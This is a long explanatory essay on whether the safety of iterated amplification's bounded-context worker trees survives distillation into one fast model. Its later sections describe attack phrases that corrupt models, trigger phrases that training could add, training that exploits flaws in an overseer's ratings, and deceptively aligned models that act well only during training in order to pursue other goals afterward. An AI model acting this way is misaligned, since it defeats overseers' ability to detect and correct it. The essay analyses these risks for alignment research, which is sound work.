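# Whether bounded-context safety survives distillation into one fast model

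## Iterated amplification and its bounded workers

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for a person to do or even to judge. Paul Christiano developed it in the second half of the 2010s, partly while at OpenAI. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to many copies of an AI model, and combines the answers. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the same answers directly, without the splitting. Copies of this new model are then used in the next round.

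Christiano argued that splitting a problem among many participants can make the process safer. If each participant sees only a small piece, a harmful input, such as a fraudulent but very persuasive argument, may never reach any of them whole. But distillation replaces the participants with one fast model that reads the entire input at once, and it is far from obvious that the group's safety carries over to that model.

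### The loop

A learning system needs a signal of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by who or what can supply that signal. A program can determine who won a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. Neither can supply a signal for setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, because no single person can take in enough of the situation to judge a decision, and waiting several years to see how the economy fared is too slow for training. Developers then tend to use a proxy, such as the satisfaction that users report, but a system that maximizes reported satisfaction may end up manipulating the users.

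Training a model to copy people avoids much of this danger, but it also limits the model to what people can do. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra presents the method as an attempt to get past that limit without giving up the safety of imitation. She starts with a person H and a model that has learned to do a personal assistant's work roughly as H would. The model has no skill that H lacks, but it is fast and H can run many copies of it. H asks one copy to schedule the client's recurring team meeting, another to order lunch and another to handle the personal budget, then uses all their results to make decisions.

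Cotra writes Amplify(H, A[n]) for H working with copies of the n-th model. The combination costs much more than a single copy of A[n], and it makes better decisions. Training on its results produces the next model:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H stays the same from round to round, and only the assistants improve. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the imitation-based version equivalently. Amp(M) is a human answering a question with access to a model M, and M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M). Distillation can also use the amplified system as a judge, whose ratings the new model learns to maximize. Christiano called this his preferred approach in comments that Chi Nguyen included in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020). In both cases, the amplified system is the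 overseer, the source of the training signal.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, is the closest working system to iterated amplification. Its network suggests moves, a slower search uses them to look ahead and find better ones, and the network then learns to predict what the search would choose. But Go's rules determine the winner, while iterated amplification has no external standard for a good answer. The standard is implicit in how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies.

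Christiano and colleagues ran the loop on five toy problems, including applying a permutation of 64 numbers up to 64 times and finding the distance between two points in a graph. A hand-written algorithm replaced H, and a second model learned to imitate how it split questions. The loop learned almost as quickly as ordinary supervised learning, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples from the algorithm, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. So the training can be stable even though its target keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up messy real problems.

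### What the tree costs

Each copy of A[n] stands in for H working with copies of the previous model, and each of those copies stands in for the same arrangement one round earlier. Unrolling this loop gives a tree with a question at the root and levels of subquestions below it, ending in questions simple enough to answer directly. One could run the tree literally, with a separate worker (a person or a model) for every call.

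Suppose each worker asks four subquestions and the tree has eight levels below the root. The bottom level alone holds 65,536 calls, and one answer takes

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁸ = 87,381 calls.

A ninth level would bring the total to 349,525 calls. Nobody would deploy an assistant that needs this many calls if a less careful competitor could answer in one. Christiano's stated aim was a system that can compete with unsafe alternatives on cost as well as ability.

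Distillation removes nearly all of this computation. In the first round the untrained model contributes nothing, so H effectively answers alone and the model learns from H's answers. In every later round H works with four copies of the current model. After nine rounds the model approximates the whole 87,381-call tree, although no training question took more than five calls. Christiano and colleagues describe the result as approximating "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

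The distilled model only approximates the amplified system. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* gives a simple account in which amplification adds some ability, distillation removes some, and the loop makes progress only while the gain exceeds the loss. If the amplified system took as little compute to run as the distilled one, there would normally be no reason to distill, since the result would be a worse copy.

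Distillation also discards the tree's structure. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to solve problems in its own way, perhaps treating as a whole a problem that the tree split into pieces. They consider this an advantage because solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient. In their experiments, the model that learned to imitate H never observed the full context of a question, while the model that answered questions encoded all of it. This is ordinary engineering, but it matters if someone cites the workers' limited view as a reason to trust the system.

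### Workers that do not read what they handle

Christiano gives two reasons to limit what a worker sees. The first is that a question may concern a hundred-page design document, and no worker has time to read all of it. The second is the risk of attacks, by which he means inputs that make an otherwise cooperative agent stop cooperating. An attack may be a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, and nobody needs to have designed it.

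Christiano distinguishes attacks from random failures. If one copy of him in a large group has a bad day and wants to wreck the project, the others can outvote that copy. An argument clever enough to talk him into sabotage is worse, because it would persuade every copy that saw it. He uses the term "security amplification" for the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one member.

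He proposed a mechanism called meta-execution. A worker receives a message containing a little text and pointers to other messages. It can open one of those messages, start a new worker and send it a message that includes some of the unopened pointers, or finish by replying to whoever asked. Each look and each message uses one unit of a fixed budget, and a worker that delegates must give the new worker part of its own budget.

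A worker might be asked whether some event E was a cause of the Great Depression, where E is a pointer to a long description. It can ask another worker, "When did E happen?", and pass the pointer along without opening it. Workers further down open the description piece by piece and report what they find. Workers can also divide up a single sentence this way. One of Christiano's test cases is a magic phrase that disables any agent that reads it. If different workers read the individual words, and others handle only abstract descriptions such as "the claim that x has property y", they can together understand the sentence without any of them reading the phrase. A worker might still arrive at the phrase in its own reasoning. Christiano suggested having workers behave somewhat randomly, so that an attacker can't reliably steer them to it.

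Pointers alone do not determine how much a worker may open, and readers of Christiano's early posts interpreted the limit differently. William Saunders sorted their interpretations into two. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who spends between fifteen minutes and a day on an input, reads as much of it as time allows, and can respond to any request in ordinary language. A low-bandwidth overseer accepts inputs only from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else along as unread pointers. This restriction applies to the original question and to every answer returned from a subquestion, so a corrupted worker cannot send a long, persuasive message up the tree.

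Saunders concluded that Christiano's approach depended on low-bandwidth oversight. He thought some people were overconfident in the approach because they pictured a large team of sensible humans, which seemed plausible, and then treated Christiano's optimism about something much stranger as further evidence.

### How small is small enough

The security argument needs a measure of question complexity. Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one worker, and k₀ the complexity of the basic questions that no one can split. Suppose k₀ is smaller than kₐ, and every question above k₀ splits into strictly simpler ones. The group can then take in a question more complex than kₐ while every piece a worker reads stays below kₐ, and is therefore too simple to contain an attack. An attack on the group would have to be more complex than an attack on one worker, and a group built from such groups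 should be harder still to attack.

Christiano sketched a definition of complexity based on rarity. Imagine drawing questions at random by some well-meaning procedure, and let µ(Q) be the chance that the procedure produces question Q. The complexity of Q is −log µ(Q), so an attack counts as complex if one would have to draw a great many questions before hitting it. Half of the time the procedure works by drawing a random question and then picking one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. A subquestion Q′ that could have come from any of the parent questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on therefore satisfies

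µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

Q′ is therefore simpler than its actual parent whenever that parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the parents' combined probability. In other words, the subquestion must not reveal which question it came from. "When did E happen?" is a good example because it could come from a question about the Great Depression or one about the Spanish flu. With sixteen subquestions per question, the threshold is 1/32, so each subquestion must omit about five bits of information about its parent. Christiano was sure that this definition was not the right one and expected somebody to improve on it, so the calculation is better read as an illustration than as a proof.

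The remaining unknown is the size of kₐ, the complexity of the simplest attack on a careful person. Christiano noted that someone who writes a question every thirty seconds writes roughly 200,000 in a working year, and he thought testers could feasibly check 100 million (10⁸) random questions for attacks. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with a number like 10³⁰, but he did not know where in between it would become unsafe. These are one researcher's intuitions about a well-briefed human worker, and no experiment supports them.

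Saunders converted the two figures into amounts of content, which makes the restriction much easier to feel:

| What a worker may see | Around 10⁸ possible inputs | Around 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey (4 bits each) | 6 | 24 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
| Words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |

So the worker that Christiano was fairly comfortable with sees about two words at a time, and at seven words he was already uncomfortable.

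A worker this restricted could be replaced by a lookup table that records what H says in response to every permitted input. At thirty seconds per entry, filling a table for 10⁸ inputs would take about 500 person-years, which is a lot of work but finite. Saunders used the table to test one's optimism about low-bandwidth oversight. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of consultations of one fixed table could accomplish some task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

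Some abilities disappear. A translator relies on a feel for whole sentences that she can't write down as rules, and in this scheme no worker sees a whole sentence. Christiano accepted that translation would get worse, and that after enough rounds the system might know no French and just recommend a dictionary. He hoped the basic questions would still form a universal core, from which a large enough group could reason about anything, including how to use outside experts safely. He was more confident about images. The claim that a picture shows a cat can rest on claims about the outline of its ears, which ultimately rest on the values of single pixels. It is less clear how this would work for two similar faces that people tell apart at a glance without knowing how.

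### Well-behaved workers, badly behaved groups

Christiano first published his proposal for security amplification in October 2016. He later wrote in an added note that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him, but that it had become clear that meta-execution could not work on its own.

Even if it holds, the argument about complexity protects only individual workers and does not cover what they do together. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Alex Zhu wrote and Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives an example about YouTube in which nobody has been attacked or means any harm. An operator wants more revenue, so one group of agents proposes more views as a subgoal. Another group, which does not know what the views are for, meets the subgoal by counting every view three times.

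Christiano had a similar worry about corrigibility, the disposition to help one's principals, keep them informed and accept their corrections. One worker might ask what the user wants and get back a rough description of the user's values. Another might then ask which action is best according to that description. Each question looks harmless, but together they make the system optimize for an approximation of what the user wants, without checking with the user. Christiano thought that being sensible would not be enough to prevent this, and that the people running the scheme would need to understand which kinds of optimization cause it and deliberately avoid them.

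A more technical version of the problem is that workers that follow pointers and exchange messages can together carry out any computation. An input might therefore act as a program and lead thousands of uncorrupted workers, step by step, to a harmful output that none of them recognizes as harmful. Computer security has a precedent in return-oriented programming, where an attacker chains together fragments of legitimate code already on the machine instead of adding new code. Narrow views may even help the attacker, since no worker sees enough to notice the pattern. Christiano awarded a prize for this objection, and I can see no answer to its argument from complexity.

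 This gap is separate from any vulnerabilities that training adds, which security amplification was never meant to remove.

Distillation would pose a problem even if someone closed all of these gaps and the tree were safe, partly because no worker in it ever read enough to be corrupted. Running the tree would still take 87,381 calls per answer, so a single model has to learn its answers, and that model will read the whole input, including whatever the tree kept sealed. The model's safety then depends on how much of the tree's safety came from its answers, which the model can learn, and how much came from the sealing.

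## What the guarantee covers and why it stops at distillation

The limit on what workers see applies to how the tree produces its answers, but distillation passes only the answers to the fast model. The loss is easiest to see if we write both systems as functions.

### Same answers, different process

Let x be the whole input, say a thousand-word message together with a question about it. Let T(x) be the tree's answer, and let S be the small set of inputs that a worker may receive. The restriction on the workers is then:

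For every x, every call made in computing T(x) has an input in S.

"Every x" includes messages that nobody has thought of and messages from a clever attacker. If someone also checks that a worker behaves acceptably on each member of S, then no message can corrupt a worker. Suppose someone has also shown that a group of well-behaved workers behaves well as a whole, so that T(x) is acceptable for every x.

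The fast model gives an answer p(x). Training adjusts p to lower its average distance from the tree's answers,

E[d(p(x), T(x))], with x drawn from D,

where D is the distribution of training inputs and d measures how far apart two answers are. If the tree rates p's answers instead of supplying its own, training raises an average rating, and what follows still applies.

The restriction does not hold for p, because p makes one call on the whole of x, and a thousand-word message is not in S. Training on T's answers could not have taught p anything equivalent either. Suppose a second system, T′, gives the same answer as T on every input but has no restriction, because a single worker reads everything. Replacing T with T′ in the formula changes nothing, so p receives the same corrections and ends up as the same model.

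The restriction is a process property, meaning a fact about how the system produces an answer, such as which part of it received which information. A behavioral property is a fact about which outputs follow which inputs, however the system computes them. "Never tells the user to send money to a stranger" is behavioral. A model can learn from a system's outputs without inheriting its process property. For example, an examiner who marks papers without seeing names cannot favor anyone by name. But a model that is trained on those marks and also given the names may start using them as a shortcut if candidates from one family happened to do well.

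### What agreement would carry over

p can read the whole input and still be as safe as the tree. If p(x) = T(x) for every x, then anything true of the tree's outputs is also true of p's, even when p can see an attack in the input. The restriction on context is only a reason to believe that the tree's outputs are acceptable. If p matched the tree exactly, it would produce the same acceptable outputs without the restriction.

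Close agreement on ordinary inputs is also realistic. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* reports that developers can now cheaply reproduce most or all of a model's performance by training an initially weaker model to imitate its outputs. A tree of thousands of calls is probably harder to imitate than a single model, but the problem with distillation is not the quality of the copies.

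Even imperfect agreement guarantees something. If p departs from the tree's answer on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D, then p fails on at most that fraction, because the tree never fails. This is an average-case guarantee, and it depends on where the inputs come from. If the inputs in use follow another distribution D′, the failure rate can rise as high as

ε × (the largest value of D′(x)/D(x) over all x).

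When some inputs become a thousand times more common than they were in training, a failure rate of one in a million can rise to one in a thousand. An attacker who has found an input x that makes p fail can send it every time, so D′(x) = 1. Since p fails on x, D(x) is at most ε, so the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing. If x never occurs in D, the training objective does not constrain p(x).

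Christiano told critics he didn't think anything would learn to approximate anything else well over all possible inputs. The difference in computation alone makes p unlikely to match the tree on every input, since the tree may make 87,381 calls to answer a question and p is a single call. Developers could keep training p on the inputs it receives in use, which would maintain its average performance as conditions change. But Christiano acknowledged that a model in use could do arbitrarily badly until someone adds corrective data, and that adding it will usually be impossible after a catastrophic failure.

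A critic pointed out another weakness of the average. It scores each answer separately, but the harm may depend on how the answers combine. A model that writes a 2,000-character program one character at a time can agree with the tree on 99.95% of its choices and still produce a program that crashes.

How much this matters depends on which claims must hold without exception. One reply to Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), a critique of Christiano's scheme, distinguishes two requirements. The first is that the system choose actions that turn out well. Good average performance has to suffice for this, because no reasoner with limited time can foresee every consequence. The second is that the system never deliberately work toward bad outcomes, and the reply argues that iterated amplification needs a worst-case guarantee of this. A small average gap between p and T is decent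 evidence of competence, but much weaker evidence that p has no inputs on which it turns against its users. The workers' restriction was meant to rule out such inputs.

### Patterns that no worker saw

Suppose a message has one unusual word near the beginning and another near the end. In the tree, the combination can affect the answer only if one worker receives other workers' reports about both words. Every report has to fit into S, so the information travels through small messages between workers that someone has checked.

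The fast model reads all thousand words directly instead of relying on reports, and training can make it respond to any combination of them. A thousand-word message has 499,500 pairs of positions and about 166 million triples, before counting the different words that could fill them. Most of these combinations will have no effect on p, but the tree's construction doesn't determine which ones do.

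Reading everything at once also gives a fast model much of its ability. But distillation doesn't by default give p the translator's feel for whole sentences that the restricted workers lost, because p learns from those workers' answers. As a result, p takes on the risk of reading whole sentences while learning to translate like a system in which no worker read one.

### A record of someone else's reasoning

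A tree can keep a log of every question, reply and message. If an answer looks wrong, an investigator can check whether the worker at the root combined its four replies sensibly. If it did, at least one reply must be wrong, and the investigator can repeat the check on the worker that gave it. In a tree with eight levels below the root, the investigator has to judge at most 32 replies to trace one error to its source, even though the tree makes more than 87,000 calls. This assumes the investigator can recognize a wrong reply, which is easier for small questions than for large ones.

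The fast model produces its answer in one go, through arithmetic on its internal numbers. An investigator could rerun the tree on the same input and read the new log, but would learn only why the tree gave its answer. If the fast model gave a different answer, which is when an explanation is needed, the log would not provide one.

Christiano had hoped for more than this. He saw amplification as a way to learn a comprehensible model of the world, one in which people understand the reasoning that makes it good, even if some of its contents are bare regularities such as "when X happens, Y tends to follow." Wei Dai asked how the model could stay comprehensible after distillation. Christiano answered that the tree would represent facts as large trees of messages and compress them. The fast model would work on the compressed versions, and a supervisor could unpack them to see their contents.

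Wei Dai noticed that "model" could mean either the description of the world, which a supervisor can unpack, or the neural network that works on that description. He asked whether a network distilled from a translation tree would be as opaque as one trained directly on pairs of sentences. Unpacking alone shows a supervisor what went into the network, but not the steps from there to the answer. Finding methods to make those steps visible is a separate problem.

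### More inputs than anyone can check

When testers have checked all 10⁸ inputs of a two-word worker and found no failures, there are none, at least if the worker always responds to the same input in the same way.

A fast model that reads 1,000 words from the same vocabulary of 10,000 has 10,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. A computer testing a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶. Most of the possible inputs are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many to test. Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) estimates that 10⁸ possibilities correspond to about ten words of typical English. At that rate, 1,000 words allow around 10⁸⁰⁰.

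So testers have to work with samples. Suppose they draw a million inputs at random from D and p fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The chance of a million clean tests falls to 5% when the failure rate q is about 3 in a million, so at 95% confidence, a million clean tests rule out only rates above that. A service that answers a billion queries a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower, but a million tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests. If the tree has to check every answer, a million tests alone require 87 billion calls.

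The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use, which may be impossible when testing for the worst failures. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the central difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need an AI to reject catastrophically dangerous options, but they cannot safely test this directly, because the test would have to give the AI a real chance to cause the catastrophe.

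### The magic phrase, read in pieces and read whole

Christiano's example of a magic phrase, "not playing solitaire," illustrates these losses. Nobody can filter the phrase out because nobody knows about the weakness. Suppose the message "Tom is not playing solitaire tonight, so you can borrow his tablet" arrives, and the user wants to know whether the tablet is free.

In the tree, three workers read "not," "playing" and "solitaire," one word each, and workers that see none of these words assemble the meaning from their reports. The result is something like "the claim that [a] has property [b]," where b points to "does not have property [c]" and c points to "is currently doing [d]." Another worker establishes that the message gives permission to borrow the tablet, and the tree answers yes.

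This protection, including the random behavior meant to keep workers from arriving at the phrase themselves, works only for unusual phrases. If the phrase were as common as "one more," Christiano would give up on protecting the agent, because the agent would not have been secure enough to begin with.

The fast model p reads the whole sentence, and whether it fails depends on what it has learned. If p had learned by imitating the original agent on whole messages, it would have learned to fail on the phrase, as the agent does. But the tree answers this message with an ordinary yes, so wherever the phrase occurs in training, p learns to respond normally, even if no one has discovered the weakness.

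If the phrase never occurs in training, p has no example of a right or wrong response to it and may well treat the sentence like any other. But developers usually start from a network already trained on a great deal of human writing, and that network might have picked up the human reaction before it learned anything from the tree.

The worse case is a phrase that only p reacts to. Suppose an accident of training makes p fail when it reads "seven green ladders". The phrase has no special effect on the original agent or any worker in the tree, so the tree's precautions don't address it. The vocabulary allows 10¹² three-word phrases, and a thousand-word message contains 998 of them. If testers fill a million such messages with random words, there is about a one in a thousand chance that this phrase appears in any of them.

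The testers would almost certainly report a clean result, and their statistics would be correct. On random messages, p fails about once in a billion, far below the limit of 3 in a million. But anyone who knows the phrase can make p fail every time. Random testing is unlikely to find such a phrase, so proposals for robust distillation include a deliberate search for failures.

### Inherited and added vulnerabilities

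"Not playing solitaire" is an inherited vulnerability. It starts with the human, and any model that imitates the human closely would also have it. "Seven green ladders" is an added vulnerability because it starts with p's own training. Christiano made this distinction when he first proposed security amplification, writing that combining it with distillation "will only remove the vulnerabilities that came from the human." Weaknesses from the learning process would remain, as would any limits on the model's ability to represent or learn a secure way of behaving. He said these problems would need separate solutions.

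This is a large concession, but what remains is still worth having. Training a model hard to win human approval is likely to push it toward whatever unreasonable things people happen to approve of. Removing human weaknesses from the training signal would prevent a whole class of such failures. Christiano aimed for a policy as secure as the learning algorithm that produced it.

A comment on Saunders's post distinguishes between defining a target, meaning good behavior that a system could in principle learn, and training a system that reliably hits it. The commenter's example of a miss is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness, a perfectly good target, but produced humans, who pursue many other things. The commenter had been optimistic about iterated amplification because it seemed to make progress on defining the target, but had come to see hitting it as "super-worrying" for this approach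 and probably for every approach based on machine learning. The tree and its restriction concern the first problem, and the second arises at distillation.

### The fast model as a worker

The restriction returns if, in the next round, p works inside another tree where each copy receives only inputs from S and cannot open the pointers it handles. Every call then has an input in S again. For example, a worker that sees two words at a time can't receive "Seven green ladders" as an input.

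Testers would still have to check p, because it could have its own two-word trigger. This time they can test every input. Running p on all 10⁸ inputs takes about as many calls as producing 1,144 answers with the full tree, although judging the outputs would take much longer. Testing only a sample would be a weak substitute even here. If each call had an independent 3-in-a-million chance of failing, about 23% of the tree's answers would contain at least one failed call.

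With so few inputs, training can also cover all of S, leaving no inputs outside D. Christiano relied on something similar when a critic objected that later rounds would include questions unlike any the early models had trained on. He answered that the tree should keep breaking down an unfamiliar question until the pieces are familiar.

Restricting p to S can limit how much computation distillation saves. The savings come from replacing many calls with one call to p, which often needs all the input those calls received between them. Four workers that each read a different pair of words read eight words in total. With a vocabulary of 10,000, eight words allow 10³² possible inputs, which is already more than the 10³⁰ that Christiano considered "pretty unsafe." If all four workers read the same two words, p can do their work and stay within S. But when a long document is split among workers,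 replacing more of them with one call saves more computation and also makes p's input more likely to fall outside S.

To keep the saving, p is deployed on its own and answers questions about whole messages, with no tree to split them up. Even if every earlier round kept strictly to S, the last distillation removes that restriction, so something else must make the finished model safe on 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ inputs.

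Saunders reports that Christiano saw another possible route, which was to improve the final model's performance on its worst inputs. Methods for doing this might make the scheme secure even with overseers who read freely and are open to attack, in which case the restriction on the workers would not be essential. But if the methods are weak, the restriction cannot secure a model that reads everything. The restriction is most useful if the methods can handle the weaknesses that training adds, but not the human weaknesses as well.

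## What training can add, and whether corrigibility carries over

A fast model can end up with weaknesses that neither the human nor the tree had. Some are accidents, like a trigger phrase that only the fast model reacts to. Others appear because training rewards them. How easily that happens depends on how developers use the tree.

### Copying the tree or pleasing it

In distillation by imitation, the fast model p copies the tree's answers T(x). Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model answers y. Training minimizes

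E[−log p(T(x) | x)], with x drawn from D,

which makes the tree's own answers as likely as possible. In distillation by reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer y and the tree gives it a rating R(x, y). Training maximizes

E[R(x, y)], with x drawn from D and y drawn from the model's answers to x.

A flaw in the tree's judgment does much more damage under reinforcement learning than under imitation. Suppose the tree would never write a certain kind of bad answer but would rate it very highly. A model trained by imitation never sees such an answer. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers, and training reinforces those that score well. If one answer in a million has the flaw, a hundred million attempts will produce about a hundred flawed answers. If these score higher than honest answers, reinforcing each one makes the next more likely. The tree could do very well in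 tests on ordinary answers and still train the model to give flawed ones.

Copying can be harder than doing better, which is a problem for the obvious remedy of using only imitation. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who debated the scheme with Christiano in 2018, argued that it is easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar can't tell from Shusaku's. Christiano agreed, and he did not expect perfect imitation of people, let alone of a tree.

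Christiano's plan combined imitation with reinforcement learning. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, imitation is mainly meant to get the new model started. Most of the assurance is supposed to come from reinforcement learning, in which the tree rates the model's work and questions it about its reasons. Christiano also expected imitation to make reinforcement learning more efficient, because the tree can demonstrate a good answer each time and the model doesn't have to find one by trial and error.

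### An attack that nobody plans

The usual hope is that the tree will notice in time if the model plans to fool it, because the tree is smarter than the model and can see some of its thinking. Wei Dai described a case where the model has no such plan. The model follows a line of thought about an unrelated topic, which happens to trigger a flaw in the tree's evaluation and earn a very high reward. Training then reinforces that line of thought, so the optimization that produces the attack comes from the training process rather than from the model's intentions.

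Limiting how much each worker reads gives some protection here, because a worker that reads two words at a time can't fall for a persuasive essay, however long training searches for one. But training can also exploit mistakes in how the workers' reports are combined, as with the triple-counted YouTube views, and this can raise a rating even if no worker is corrupt.

Hubinger, in an exchange with Wei Dai, agreed that the concern was real. His main answer was that training proceeds in small steps. If an attack develops gradually, a tree built from an earlier version of the model should be able to inspect the later versions, find where the attack began and retrain from just before that point. With 1,000 saved versions, a binary search finds the last acceptable one in about ten inspections. Hubinger also expected the training process to be much less clever than the model, so he worried more about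 attacks that the model devised. He accepted that his answer fails if training can easily reach a model that the tree confidently and wrongly accepts, without passing through anything that looks suspicious.

Wei Dai replied that a dumb process with enough computing power could eventually find every attack. He also doubted that training would always move in small steps. Since people sometimes improve things in leaps, he argued, some algorithm must be able to as well, and developers might adopt it. Hubinger said this would surprise him. His defense therefore depends on a prediction about future training methods, and iterated amplification is supposed to keep up with whatever methods competitors use.

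Hubinger and Wei Dai turned out to be discussing different schemes. Hubinger's version trained the answers by imitation and used the tree's judgment only to check whether the model was transparent. Wei Dai had in mind the plan he attributed to Christiano and Ought, a research organization that worked on splitting up questions, in which reinforcement learning trains the answers too. He was much more optimistic about Hubinger's version because it has fewer ratings to exploit. Hubinger mostly agreed, and he was more skeptical than Christiano about moving away from imitation. But he also thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive and preferred to filter out strange inputs in some other way, so his version exposes the workers to more of the input.

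### A goal that fits the training data

Even if the tree's judgment were perfect, a network trained to imitate it might have a goal that its developers didn't choose. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on a goal it represents internally. Training is an optimizer, because it searches for network settings that do well on the training objective. The network it finds may also be an optimizer, called an inner optimizer, with its own goal. Developers write the training objective, but the inner optimizer's goal is whatever goal happened to produce good results in training.

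Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The training objective is

O = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise.

An agent might instead learn the goal

O′ = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise.

In these mazes both goals lead to the same behavior and earn the same reward, so training does not favor either one. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent with the goal O′ will skillfully navigate to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned. The maze is a thought experiment, but the point about training holds for any two goals that lead to the same behavior on all the training data.

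The training data fits a fast model whose goal is to answer as the tree would. It also fits a model that aims to answer this way only while training continues, in order to achieve something else afterward, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Such a model can match every answer in the training set, so the imitation formula gives it the same score as an honest model and never corrects it. Their answers could differ when they read something that could not have occurred in training, such as a news story from the following year.

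Ordinary tests can't settle whether a model is an inner optimizer, because that depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer. A model that fails because of an accidental trigger may produce nonsense, whereas an inner optimizer that departs from the tree keeps its abilities and uses them for its own goal.

Outer alignment is the problem of defining a good target, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the model to pursue it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* judges each proposal on both because most earlier work had focused on the outer problem. Wei Dai thought his unplanned attack was probably an outer problem, since the tree's ratings themselves were wrong. Imitation reduces that danger but doesn't solve the inner problem.

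One of Christiano's critics imagined a model that spends 99% of its thinking on good behavior and a well-hidden 1% on working out whether training is over. Christiano didn't think training's pressure against wasted effort was enough on its own to make such a model unlikely. But he expected the harmful part to survive training only if it was entangled with parts that do useful work, which might make it easier to find.

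### What has to survive each round

The safety case for repeating the loop is an argument by induction. The human H starts with some desirable property. If amplification and distillation both preserve it, every later model has it too. Bounded context can't be this property, because the first distillation already produces a model that reads everything. Bounded context only supports the amplification step, by helping to show that a group of good workers stays good.

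Christiano's candidate, set out in *Corrigibility* (2017), is corrigibility in the broad sense of helping people stay informed and in control. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses a narrower definition, calling a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to its goal.

The argument for corrigibility starts from the kind of successors an agent prefers. An agent usually prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if it has learned a slightly wrong version of H's preferences, it will pass on the error, and later rounds may add to it. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share H's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that H would rather have the approximation improve than get worse. Christiano concluded that developers only need to get close enough for the agent to start helping them with the rest, and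 he described the target as a broad basin of attraction.

A simple equation shows what this claim requires. Let eₙ be the distance between the n-th model and a fully corrigible one, let r be the share of that error that survives the next round, and let δ be the new error that each distillation adds:

eₙ₊₁ = r·eₙ + δ.

If each round corrects half of the existing error, then r = 1/2, and an error that starts at zero never exceeds 2δ. If no round corrects anything, then r = 1, and the error reaches 100δ after 100 rounds. Christiano is in effect claiming that r is below 1 as long as the error is small. His argument is informal, and no measurement of r supports it.

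The equation also assumes that errors arrive a little at a time. Deceptive alignment is a large error that can arrive all at once, and a deceptively aligned model would not help anyone correct it. Christiano granted that some small changes to a mind could push it out of the basin, and that learned corrigibility "is not itself an adequate protection" against failures of robustness. But if gradual drift corrects itself, developers can concentrate on looking for distinct, serious failures.

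He therefore asked for two guarantees about each model: a performance guarantee, that it does well on average over the tasks it actually faces, and a control guarantee, that it never actively works against its overseers on any input. A critic expressed the combination as a single score,

E[f(x, p(x))] − max c(x, p(x)),

where f measures how good an answer is and c how catastrophic. The average is over inputs from D, but the maximum is over every possible input, so one terrible answer lowers the score however rare it is.

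Christiano thought it might be possible to guarantee that a neural network avoids catastrophe on every possible input, hopeless as that sounds, because the requirement is so narrow. He defined a catastrophe as a failure that nobody could ever recover from, even if it happened in the laboratory. A model can be far too cautious about actions that might cause one without becoming much less useful.

One critic objected that this stops being true when the AI is doing important work, such as helping to prevent a nuclear war, because avoiding catastrophe then depends on all of the AI's reasoning and can't be handled as a separate, easier task. Splitting the work into many small decisions and taking votes helps when the copies make independent errors, but not when they all make the same mistake. Christiano answered such objections by limiting the aim. He treated a model that tries to prevent a war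 and fails as having made a mistake, which is a separate problem from a model that tries to cause a war.

### Whether a tree that is usually right can catch everything

The induction is most vulnerable at distillation, where the tree has to detect anything harmful that training has put into the new model. Under the performance guarantee, the tree does well on average, and under the control guarantee, the tree itself does no harm. Neither ensures that it can recognize harm in another model. A critic suggested that the argument needs a third guarantee, that the tree detects every violation in any model the process might produce.

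Christiano answered that average performance could be enough. The tree's task is roughly to find an input on which the new model behaves malignly, if there is one. A tree that is good at this task will probably succeed, even if it is unreliable on some other questions.

The critic's counterexample was a tree that might correctly check every model that training could have produced except the one it actually did. Its average over possible models would be excellent, but the dangerous model would still pass. Christiano replied that he was not averaging over possible models. About half of the tree's tasks would be checks of the current model, repeated as it changes. A tree that failed all of these checks could get only about half of its tasks right, so a good average would rule out this failure.

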